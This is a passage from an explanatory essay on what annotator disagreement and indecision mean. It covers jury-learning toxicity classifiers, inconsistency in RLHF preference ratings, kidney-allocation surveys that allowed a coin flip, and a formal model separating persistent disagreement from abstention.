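| **One annotator's rating, Asian annotators** | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| **Average rating from ten annotators** | 0.41 | 0.27 |

A version given each annotator's groups but not their individual records had an average error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from data on individuals, who often differ from others in their group.

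The researchers also asked 18 moderators from online communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the responses. The proportion of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's, mostly on comments the annotators had disagreed on more than usual. But the model changed as well as the jurors, so it may account for some of these differences. A comparison with a jury that matched the original annotators would have separated the two effects.

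### One predicted rating per juror

For each juror and comment, the network outputs a single number, the predicted rating. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

Suppose a juror finds both 0 and 2 defensible for a certain kind of comment, and gives each rating half the time. Always predicting 0 or always predicting 2 would give an average squared error of 2, while always predicting 1 would give an error of 1, the lowest possible. A juror who firmly rates every such comment 1 would get the same prediction. Both jurors would count as voting "toxic", although the first would have called such comments harmless half the time.

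In practice the model has even less information. If an annotator rates each comment once, the data include her 0 or 2 but not whether she hesitated. The system's measure of uncertainty doesn't help either, because it records how often the verdict changes when different people are on the jury. If twelve jurors were torn but their predicted ratings all happened to be 2, the jury would look unanimous.

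### Annotators who change their labels

A single rating would summarise a juror well if she always gave the same one. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this by asking crowdworkers to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, chosen because the original annotators had disagreed about them. The 16 people who completed both rounds repeated their label 74.2% of the time.

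In the offensive-language task, which had only two possible labels, annotators agreed with their own earlier label 74.4% of the time and with another annotator's label 68.3% of the time, a gap of only 6.1 percentage points. Even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of her labels, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people. People would probably be more consistent on less contentious comments.

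The two rates are also connected, because annotators who change their own labels will disagree with each other more often. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) makes a similar point about photographs, that some of the variation between two annotators would probably occur even if one person labeled the same photograph twice.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two rates would reveal why people disagree. If annotators contradict each other but not themselves, they probably have different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or have several valid answers, or the annotators may have been careless. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement rates, and they often disagreed with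 each other. The study is therefore better evidence that annotators change their labels than of why they do.

Other studies have found steadier annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, their ratings never changed by more than one point, although ratings often differed between people. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They chose only one label in 83% of responses, which suggests that much of the variation was between people with clear judgments.

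However, a single label does not always reflect a firm judgment. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that some annotators add a second label much more readily than others. Someone who rarely adds one may have clear views, or may just habitually choose one answer.

### Asking one person for a spread

Researchers can also ask an annotator how sure she is, instead of inferring it from contradictions in her answers. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 people to classify small photographs, most of them hard to identify. Each person gave the most likely label and its probability, could add a second label and probability, and marked any labels they considered definitely wrong.

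Collins and colleagues use a hypothetical image to show what a single label loses. If every annotator thinks the image is 51% likely to show one thing and 49% likely to show another, they all choose the first label, and the data show complete agreement. When annotators gave probabilities instead, six per image were enough to train classifiers about as well as 51 who gave single labels. But each response took about 32 seconds instead of 1.8, so the total time per image roughly doubled, from 92 seconds to 192.

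The method is harder to apply to toxicity. A photograph either shows a frog or does not, and the probabilities express doubt about which is true. But a juror may understand a comment perfectly and still find both verdicts defensible. If she writes "50% toxic", she could mean that both are defensible, that she is unsure of the platform's rules, or that she expects half of its users to be offended.

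Collins and colleagues also encouraged participants to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, so the spread in one person's answer may partly reflect their estimate of how much people disagree. That could be useful for identifying photographs, but a moderator who wants to know whether a juror is torn would need to omit that instruction.

### Inconsistent ratings of AI systems

Similar problems affect the ratings that developers use to align language models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. They looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same annotator, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

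| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PRISM** | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| **PluriHarms** | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The two rates for PRISM can differ this much if the more consistent annotators contributed most of the pairs. The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by many people. In four of these pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. In the other three, the prompts had equivalent meanings, yet 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

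Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who had no real opinion. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Four cases looked like errors, such as careless reading, and one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

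They call the other 14 constructed preferences, meaning answers that people form on the spot. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could legitimately judge that answer balanced or evasive. Such cases are the best candidates for parity in the data, but the scores alone do not show that both were permissible. In PluriHarms, someone gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0, surely by mistake, to another with the same meaning.

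#### Why inconsistency is not yet parity

Parity requires that either judgment be permissible, whereas an inconsistent annotator may be tired, influenced by the wording or wrong. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asked annotators to review their own labels and explanations. Afterwards, fewer items had more than one label, so some of the apparent variation had been error.

People may also come to understand a task differently. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). If each had been choosing freely between defensible scores, the two would have had no reason to move closer together. A shared change in how they understood the task would explain this better.

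Parity can also exist without inconsistency. A juror who thinks it defensible either to remove mild insults or to leave them up may still always vote to leave them up, out of habit or because she has committed herself to that policy in Chang's sense. If asked repeatedly, she would give the same answer each time and so look certain.

Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain them all. They suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and interpreting constructed preferences with caution. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so removing inconsistent annotators also removes a more permissive view. If some of the removed annotators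 found both verdicts defensible, those who remain would look more sharply divided than the original group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Two juries that split five to five

Suppose a town's discussion forum uses a model to predict how a jury of ten would judge the comment "Anyone who voted for this car park is a moron." The model predicts five votes for removing it and five for keeping it.

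The model can output the same split for two ten-person juries that are divided for different reasons. On the first jury, five people are certain that insults have no place on the forum, and five are certain that people should be free to be rude about politics. Each would consider the opposite verdict a mistake. On the second jury, all ten people find both verdicts defensible and vote for whichever occurs to them first.

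If real jurors voted again a week later, the first jury would split five to five again. If each member of the second jury voted as if by tossing a coin, there would be only about a 25% chance of another even split and about a 34% chance that at least seven would vote the same way. The jury model would not show this difference, because it predicts the same rating for a juror each time.

With the first jury, the moderator must settle a dispute, and she overrules five people whether she keeps the comment or removes it. She should find out who is on each side and why, especially whether the people who want the comment removed are the ones it insults. She might consider a compromise, such as hiding the comment behind a warning. She should also explain her decision, including her choice of jury, and allow an appeal.

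With the second jury, she can choose either verdict without overriding any of the ten jurors. Adding jurors to break the tie would be pointless if they were torn as well, and a compromise would not help because the jurors are not in conflict. She would do better to adopt a rule, such as leaving mild insults up, and apply it to similar comments so that users get equal treatment. She should still listen to the commenter and the people he insulted, who may have firm views even though the jurors do not.

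The tool that searches for a different jury might find that replacing one man with a woman would change the verdict. She could then conclude that the outcome depended on gender, even though the votes were arbitrary.

### What the method was meant to fix

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning so that majorities could not outvote minorities unnoticed. A classifier trained on majority labels does not show whose views it has left out, and the one they tested was least accurate for Black annotators of the racial groups compared. Jury learning requires developers to choose whose views count, and Gordon and colleagues want them to publish that choice so that others can challenge it. They also acknowledge that a developer could select a prejudiced jury or use the jury to avoid responsibility for the platform's decisions.

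For this purpose, one rating per juror is a reasonable simplification. Ignoring a minority with firm views is usually a worse mistake than treating a hesitant juror as certain, and modelling individuals can reveal disagreement both within and between groups. A model that gave each group a single rating would hide both a woman who disagrees with most other women and one who is undecided.

But knowing which jurors are torn could also help minorities. Suppose five of twelve jurors are certain that a comment is a slur against people like them. The other seven vote to keep it, but would find removing it equally defensible. The jury model's output is seven to five for keeping the comment, although all twelve could accept its removal.

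### Models that separate kinds of variation

Researchers often group these situations together. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed "human label variation" as a single term for genuine disagreement, subjectivity and cases where several answers are plausible. The term encourages developers to keep data they might otherwise discard, but they still need to work out which kind of variation they have.

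Some newer models partly separate the sources of disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each annotator's competence and the systematic differences between groups, so that it can filter out spam without treating a minority view as error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into parts that come from the item, the annotator and the interactions between them. In its case study, ambiguous items did not explain all the disagreement, because some annotators also had stable tendencies. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of such methods by Xu and Jurgens (2026), still lists combining several sources of variation as an open challenge.

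*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) comes closest to what the two juries would need. It represents disagreement between annotators separately from each annotator's confidence and reliability. A jury model that used this information could distinguish ten confident votes from ten hesitant ones.

Low confidence is different from parity. *Subjective Logic Encodings* treats an annotator's confidence as a sign of how uncertain the measurement is, and mentions borderline examples, difficult tasks and unclear guidelines as causes of doubt. Better guidelines might remove a juror's doubts about what counts as an insult. But she could be fully confident that both verdicts on the car park comment are defensible, and a confidence score would not distinguish her from someone equally confident that only one is.

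*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. When two annotators gave a post different labels, the words they highlighted as evidence overlapped substantially in 73.1% of cases. They seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. The labels don't show this overlap, or whether someone who chose "offensive" would have accepted "hateful" as a reasonable verdict. Predicting each annotator's label separately did not make a classifier more accurate on these posts.

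## Kidney allocation surveys with a "cannot decide" answer

Researchers based largely at Duke University have studied for several years how members of the public would allocate scarce kidneys. Their early surveys made every respondent pick a patient, but a later one let respondents decline to choose.

### Forced comparisons and one set of weights

A person who needs a kidney may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such patient-donor pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, proposed using people's moral judgments to break these ties.

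The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They gave each attribute two values, which made eight patient profiles, and showed all 28 pairs of profiles to another 289 people. Each person had to choose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney, so the survey produced 8,092 choices.

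The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to combine the choices. The scores below correspond to exp(r) in the earlier formula, so the ratio of two profiles' scores gives the odds that a respondent would choose the first over the second. The highest score is set to 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | One drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
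| **30** | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| **30** | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| **70** | One drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| **30** | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| **70** | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| **70** | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| **70** | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

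According to these scores, a randomly chosen respondent would prefer the first patient to the second about 81% of the time. Each respondent saw each pair only once, so the survey couldn't distinguish someone who could have gone either way from someone with a firm view. In effect, the weights treat every split as a difference between respondents. But Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that moral judgments are inconsistent within individuals as well as across them. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) also used survey data from the Duke team and, as its title indicates, addressed differences in preferences.

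Freedman and colleagues then simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The original algorithm matched about 62% of pairs whatever the patient's profile. The weighted algorithm matched about as many overall, but it matched pairs with the top profile nearly twice as often as pairs with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) hardly changed the results, so tie-breaking depended on the order of the profiles rather than the size of the gaps between their weights.

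### Letting respondents flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when respondents do not have to choose a patient. In their first study, 122 people answered the same 15 questions about pairs of patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. Sixty people had to pick a patient. The other 62 could also choose "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%. The number of people who chose the coin ranged from 7 on one question to 35 on another.

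An analyst who wants a winner could discard the coin flips or count each as half a vote for each patient. If either method recovered what people would do when forced, the two groups should give similar results. They did not:

| Group and method | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| **Forced to choose** | 83.4% |
| **Coin allowed, flips discarded** | 88.7% |
| **Coin allowed, flips split in half** | 77.3% |

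McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods (p < 0.01), but their test probably overstates the certainty because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent. About 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient to match the forced group. Many people who would rather flip a coin therefore seem to lean one way when they have to choose.

People can lean toward one option without firmly preferring it. In one comparison the researchers describe, two patients are identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When respondents had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. These patients are unlikely to be on a par, because no plausible weighting of the attributes would rank the heavier drinker higher. Respondents may have thought that one drink was too small a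 difference to decide who gets a kidney.

### Five models of indecision

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out why people choose the coin. In one group, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs with the coin as an option. Another 132 people did the same task without it. The researchers excluded the 26 people in the first group who never chose the coin from their analysis, and they do not report how often the group chose it overall.

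Each model assumes that a person values a patient by a weighted sum of the three attributes, u, and has a threshold λ (lambda). Every possible answer gets a score S, and the chance of an answer is exp(S) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all the answers. In the small-difference model, for example, the scores are:

- u(a) − u(b) for choosing patient a
- u(b) − u(a) for choosing patient b
- λ for flipping a coin

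The coin therefore becomes more likely as the two patients get closer in value. The table gives the number of people for whom each model fitted best:

| Model | When a person is undecided | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small difference** | The patients are close in value | 29 | 26 |
| **Large difference** | The patients are far apart in value | 11 | 31 |
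| **Both bad** | Both patients fall below a threshold | 8 | 1 |
| **Both good** | Both patients exceed a threshold | 22 | 1 |
| **Conflict** | Neither patient is better on every attribute | 0 | 2 |

A small neural network fitted best for 30 people in the first group and 61 in the second, while simpler baselines fitted best for the rest. But the network largely memorised its training data. For the typical person who had a coin option, it predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing.

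No single model described everyone, and the models differed little in fit. For people with the coin option, the both-good model typically assigned a probability of about 44% to the answer a person chose, and the small-difference model about 43%. A standard model without a special account of indecision assigned 41%, and guessing among three answers would give 33%. McElfresh and colleagues were surprised that the large-difference model did well, since it is odd to be undecided when one patient is clearly better. They could not explain why the both-good model fitted 22 people who had the coin option but only one who did not. People may reason differently when the option is missing, or the researchers' assumptions about forced answers may be wrong.

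#### Why a small difference is not parity

McElfresh and colleagues connect the small-difference model with Chang's paper on parity. But the model cannot represent Rabinowicz's four trips. If a traveller always takes the $100 bonus but is undecided between continents, the model requires

u(x+) − u(x) > λ and u(y+) − u(y) > λ

u(x+) − u(y) < λ and u(y+) − u(x) < λ

Adding the inequalities on the first line gives u(x+) + u(y+) − u(x) − u(y) > 2λ. Adding those on the second line shows that the same sum is less than 2λ, which is a contradiction. The model describes options that are nearly equal, but options on a par can differ greatly in every respect.

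The conflict model can represent the trips, but it lets a tiny advantage in one attribute block a huge advantage in another, as with the cars ranked by speed and comfort. Its poor fit suggests that people trade attributes off, not that parity is absent. A better model of parity would give each person a range of permissible weights and predict a coin flip when different weights in that range rank the options differently, much like Wang's proposal for AI agents. McElfresh and colleagues did not test such a model.

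#### Fitting a group

They also fitted models to groups and again tested them on unseen answers. For 20 "representatives" with the coin option, the both-good model and a mixture of two indecision models did best. For a larger population, with 100 people in the training data, the neural network did best, with a typical probability of about 46% per answer, compared with 42% for the small-difference model.

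A model that learned each person's preferences separately and then picked a person at random reached only 39% in the larger population. The researchers had just 20 training answers from each person, and with so few, a single model for everybody can predict better even when it describes nobody very well. The result therefore doesn't show that people had similar preferences.

### How often people reverse themselves

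Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) returned to forced choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six questions across sessions, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their attributes. They analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. They measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated question, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

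In the larger study, stability was at least 99% on three questions designed to have an obvious answer, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on three controversial questions. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six questions.

In one controversial question, people chose between an underweight patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, and an obese patient who had no dependents and would gain 20. The first had also waited longer, and the second would be able to work more. Of all the answers, 52.9% favoured the first patient. On average, people chose their usual patient 86.4% of the time, compared with about 59% if everyone had answered by tossing a coin 20 times. Most of the nearly even split must therefore have come from people who leaned consistently in opposite directions. But around eight people chose their usual patient less than 70% of the time, and a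 pooled result would count them the same way as the others.

These reversals do not look like carelessness. On all three controversial questions, people took longer when they gave the answer they chose less often. On the question above, they took 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. A pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.54 on the controversial questions). This may partly result from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights from answers that included the repeated questions. Someone who kept changing her answer would therefore tend to get similar scores for the two patients. Still, the longer response times suggest that these were hard choices.

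The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from different sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with one another, because the models of different people were each trained on all of a person's sessions and were therefore less noisy than the single-session models. Even models trained on the answers of an imaginary person who always followed the same rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

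When a survey forces a choice, it is unclear why someone reverses their answer. They may have changed their mind, or they may have thought all along that either patient was an acceptable choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeats six questions twice in each session and again across sessions, which could help distinguish a lasting change from wavering on the same day.

### What people say about hard choices

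Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* and asked them to explain their choices. Six expressed uncertainty, and four changed an opinion they had given earlier. One of the four had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then noticed they were using it as a sign of quality of life.

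The interviews included two controversial questions from the earlier study, one of which matches the choice between 10 years with a dependent and 20 years without. One participant called it "really difficult" and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose the patient who would gain more years. Another said the positives and negatives "cancel each other out" and chose the patient who had waited longer. A survey would have recorded one vote for each patient, as it would for two people with firm, opposing views.

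Four other participants were undecided because they wanted more information about the patients, which they said could change their answer. One of them had tried giving each patient points and was still struggling when the totals seemed equal. This struggle looks more like a gap in Rabinowicz's sense than a tie. Another participant made a choice but said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Another welcomed the idea of letting a computer decide, so as not to feel guilty.

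Twenty interviews are too few to estimate reliably how common each reason is in the population, and people may not know why they hesitate. But the interviews do show that people hesitate for several reasons, which neither the forced choices nor the coin could establish.

### What an undecided answer can mean

Undecided answers could have at least five meanings, and each calls for a different follow-up question:

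| Possible meaning | How to check | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | Apply the small-improvement test | People flipped coins even when one patient had a small advantage |
| **Parity** | If she is still undecided after the improvement, ask whether either choice would be reasonable | None of the studies asked this |
| **Ignorance** | Give her the information she says is missing | Four interviewees wanted more information |
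| **Avoiding responsibility** | Let a doctor or a computer make the choice | One interviewee liked the idea of handing the decision over |
| **Fairness** | Ask whether both patients should have an equal chance, whichever she prefers | The coin is a natural way to express this view |

Someone who lacks information, wants to avoid responsibility or favours a lottery could also remain undecided after an improvement. A researcher would have to rule out these explanations before concluding that the patients are on a par.

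The wording also matters because "Flip a coin" is a way of allocating the kidney, so a respondent can choose it confidently because she thinks it is fair. She may avoid that answer if she finds the patients on a par but agrees with Chang that parity rules out an arbitrary pick, or if she needs more information. Separate answers such as "either would be acceptable", "I need to know more" and "someone else should decide" would distinguish some of these cases, if respondents understood their own reasons.

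### Keeping undecided answers in the weights

How much the undecided answers affect the weights depends on what an analyst does with them. On question 10 of the first coin study, 22 people chose the more popular patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped a coin. The forced group split 54 to 6. On question 5, the figures were 37, 0 and 25, against 51 to 9 in the forced group. If an analyst fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each question alone, the ratio of the two patients' scores would be:

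| Treatment of undecided answers | Question 5 | Question 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Force a choice** | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| **Discard them** | No finite value | 4.4 |
| **Split them in half** | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Discarding the coin flips makes question 5 look unanimous, although 40% of the group did not choose a patient. Splitting the flips between the patients makes the two on question 10 look almost equal, which is reasonable only if the people who flipped were indifferent.

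It is better to keep the coin flip as a third answer than to hide the indecision in the patients' scores. The small-difference model reproduces the results of question 10 exactly, including a coin flip 56% of the time, with a difference in value of 0.74 and a threshold of 1.21. But the other models could also be fitted to a single question, so an analyst would need answers to many different questions to tell which explanation was best.

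Undecided answers can also change the winner. McElfresh and colleagues give an invented example in which X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when people have to choose. When people can abstain, Y wins by 5 votes to 4 with 7 undecided, because most of X's original votes came from people who did not want to choose.

In the actual coin study, the same patient was more popular in both groups on all 15 questions. Changing the size of the weights would probably make little difference here, since the exchange algorithm depends on the order of the profiles, not the gaps between them. On question 10, the algorithm would favour the more popular patient whenever the two were otherwise tied, even though most people who were offered a coin flip chose it. To act on their answer, the exchange would have to give the two profiles equal weight and choose between them at random.

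Whether it should do so depends on why people were undecided. If they found the patients equal or on a par, or thought a lottery was fair, a random choice would not override their judgment. If they lacked information, the exchange should first ask doctors to supply it. If they only wanted to avoid responsibility, their lean towards one patient might be a real preference. The patients themselves also care who gets the kidney, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, so they would have a claim to a fair procedure even if every respondent was undecided.

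## What forced choices, repeated questions and abstentions can reveal

Offering people a coin flip and repeating questions each revealed something about their views on kidney allocation that a single forced choice did not. The workshop paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out mathematically what each form of question can show about why answers differ.

### Direction, disagreement and abstention

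Suppose a survey asks many people to choose between patients A and B. In the model, each person has a stable type, which covers her values, her understanding of the task and her other lasting traits. On any one occasion she prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference, which can mean a tie, indecision, refusal or incomparability.

Her lean, m, is the chance that she prefers A minus the chance that she prefers B. If she prefers A 60% of the time, B 10% of the time and neither 30% of the time, m is 0.5. Three quantities then describe how the population responds to the question:

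- μ (mu), the average direction, is the average of m over everyone.
- τ (tau), persistent disagreement, is the variance of m, or the average squared distance between a person's lean and μ. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean, and 1 if half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- α (alpha), the non-binary share, is the average chance of having no strict preference.

In the model, a person with no strict preference tosses a fair coin when the survey forces a choice. The share of people who choose A is then (1 + μ)/2, so a 70% share means μ is 0.4.

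### What anonymous forced choices leave open

In an anonymous survey, nothing links one answer to another from the same person. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. The same data could come from any τ and α, neither of them negative, that satisfy two conditions:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The first condition holds because someone who has no strict preference 30% of the time can lean by at most 0.7 in either direction. The second holds because m lies between −1 and 1, so m² is never larger than |m|. The average of m² is therefore at most 1 − α, and τ is that average minus μ².

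If 70% of people choose A, for example, everyone might prefer A on 70% of occasions, which makes both τ and α zero. Or 70% of people might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% might prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and toss coins, which makes α 0.6 and τ 0.24.

The ambiguity is greatest when the answers split evenly, so that μ is 0. Here are three populations that would produce an even split:

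| Population | τ | α | One forced choice | Same person asked twice | Abstention allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise**: everyone picks A or B at random each time | 0 | 0 | 50% choose A | Half contradict themselves | Nobody abstains |
| **Lasting split**: half always prefer A, half always B | 1 | 0 | 50% choose A | Nobody contradicts herself | Nobody abstains |
| **Hidden abstention**: nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% choose A | Half contradict themselves | Everyone abstains |

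For any two of these populations, a test that uses only anonymous forced choices will be wrong about one of them at least half the time, however large the survey.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions reveal τ. Let D_between be the chance that two different people give different answers, and D_within the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. Then

D_between − D_within = τ/2

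This follows from counting A as +1 and B as −1. Two answers then differ with probability (1 − p)/2, where p is the average of their product. For two different people, p is μ². For the same person asked twice, p is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. The probability that the answers differ is therefore τ/2 higher for two different people than for one person asked twice.

The agreement rates in the annotation studies can be used to estimate τ. In Abercrombie and colleagues' offensive-language task, people agreed with themselves 6.1 percentage points more often than with others, so the average τ was only about 0.12. In the kidney survey by Boerstler and colleagues, people chose their usual patient 86.4% of the time on one controversial question. This implies a typical lean of about 0.73 towards one patient or the other, and a τ of roughly 0.5 or more. Both studies were small, but lasting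 disagreement seems to explain much more of the split over kidneys than over offensive language.

The formula requires a person's two answers to be independent given her type. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, the estimate of τ will be too high. The formula also requires her type to stay the same, so people who change their understanding of the task between rounds would distort the estimate.

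Repeating a forced choice cannot separate noise from hidden abstention. In both populations, people contradict themselves half the time.

### Letting people abstain

If people can abstain, α is the share who do, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. A single round of answers does not reveal τ, because nobody abstains in either the noisy or the divided population.

The assumption that undecided people toss a fair coin is doubtful, because the coin study by McElfresh and colleagues suggests that many of them lean one way when they have to choose. Saravanan and colleagues cover this possibility in an appendix. If undecided people favour one option when pushed, a forced-choice survey measures

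μ + cα

where c runs from −1, if they all choose B, to 1, if they all choose A. In the coin study, the more popular patient's lead was about 0.55 of all answers when people could flip a coin and 0.67 when they had to choose. Since α was about 0.30, c would be about 0.4.

If researchers don't know c, forced choices do not even determine μ. Suppose again that 70% of people choose A. They might all have no preference and lean towards A only when forced to choose, while the other 30% firmly prefer B. Then μ would be −0.3 despite the large majority for A.

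Saravanan and colleagues' α also combines every reason for abstaining. They show that separate answers for "tie" and "incomparable" would reveal the share of each. Asking the same people twice, with the option to abstain each time, would show whether some consistently abstain more than others, and whether those people also tend to lean towards A or B.

### A simulation with synthetic data

Developers might use these quantities to decide what to do about a disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking for more information or abstaining if α is above a threshold. If α is low but τ is high, they suggest personalising the system's behaviour. If both are low, they suggest treating the disagreement as noise and averaging it out.

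They tested the rule on 360 synthetic questions, divided equally among the three situations, with a threshold of 0.15 for both quantities. For the noisy questions, τ and α were both 0.02. In each of the other two groups, one of them was 0.35 instead. All three groups had the same values of μ, so they could not be distinguished by forced choices. Each question received 512 anonymous forced answers, plus 2 to 64 repeated pairs and an equal number of answers that allowed abstention.

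With forced answers alone, the best strategy was to guess between lasting disagreement, abstention and noise, which was right a third of the time. Adding repeated questions made it possible to identify lasting disagreement but not to tell abstention from noise, while adding only the option to abstain made it possible to identify abstention but not to tell lasting disagreement from noise. All three could be reliably identified only when repeated questions and abstentions were combined.

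The simulation used no human answers and trained no reward model. A program generated the answers from the same equations that the theorems use, so the results support the mathematics but do not show that annotators behave this way. The method could also require a lot of repeated answers. Even with 64 repeated pairs for a question, chance typically moves the estimate of τ by about 0.12, almost the whole distance between 0.02 and the threshold. To guarantee with 95% probability that all 360 decisions are correct, the paper's formula requires about 20,000 repeated pairs per question. That guarantee is conservative, but few annotation projects could repeat questions at close to that scale.

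The rule for lasting disagreement also assumes that different people can receive different outcomes. This is true of a chatbot, which can give two users different answers, but not when two groups disagree about who should get a single kidney, because only one patient can receive it.

### Ranking three options

We can know that people differ without knowing what each type of person prefers. According to Saravanan and colleagues, *Direct preference optimization with unobserved preference heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) found that binary comparisons were not enough to identify the hidden types in the setting it studied, but that richer answers, such as rankings of more than two options, could be enough.

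Two populations can rank responses differently and still produce the same anonymous pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses a > b > c and the other half ranks them c > b > a, while a second population is split evenly between b > a > c and c > a > b. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but the response that nobody ranks last is b in the first and a in the second. A developer looking for a compromise would need to know which population she had, and she could find out by asking people to rank all three responses.

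Chidambaram and colleagues call such answers "ternary" because they concern three options. The survey that allows abstention is ternary in a different sense, since it offers three possible answers about two options. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, some newer training methods estimate the hidden types and fit a separate policy to each at the same time.

Rankings of three options would help developers see where people disagree, but a ranking, like any stated preference, doesn't show which other rankings the person would have found reasonable.

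### An expert who may answer "incomparable"

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let a single expert report incomparability directly. The expert compares two possible courses of action and gives one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, she is indifferent, or the two are incomparable.

Drago and colleagues point out that researchers usually discard pairs that an expert cannot rank, and they cite psychological evidence against doing so. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. In a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to make one. An expert might also call two options incomparable because the question is ambiguous or she lacks information, but Drago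 and colleagues model only conflicts between objectives.

#### The formula

Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model extends the formula that developers use for reward models. It gives each option a separate value for each objective and takes the differences between the two options. Let S be the sum of these differences. Let D measure how unequal they are: subtract the average difference from each, square the results, add them up and take the square root. The four labels then get these scores:

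- First better: S/2
- Second better: −S/2
- Indifferent: A
- Incomparable: γD + B

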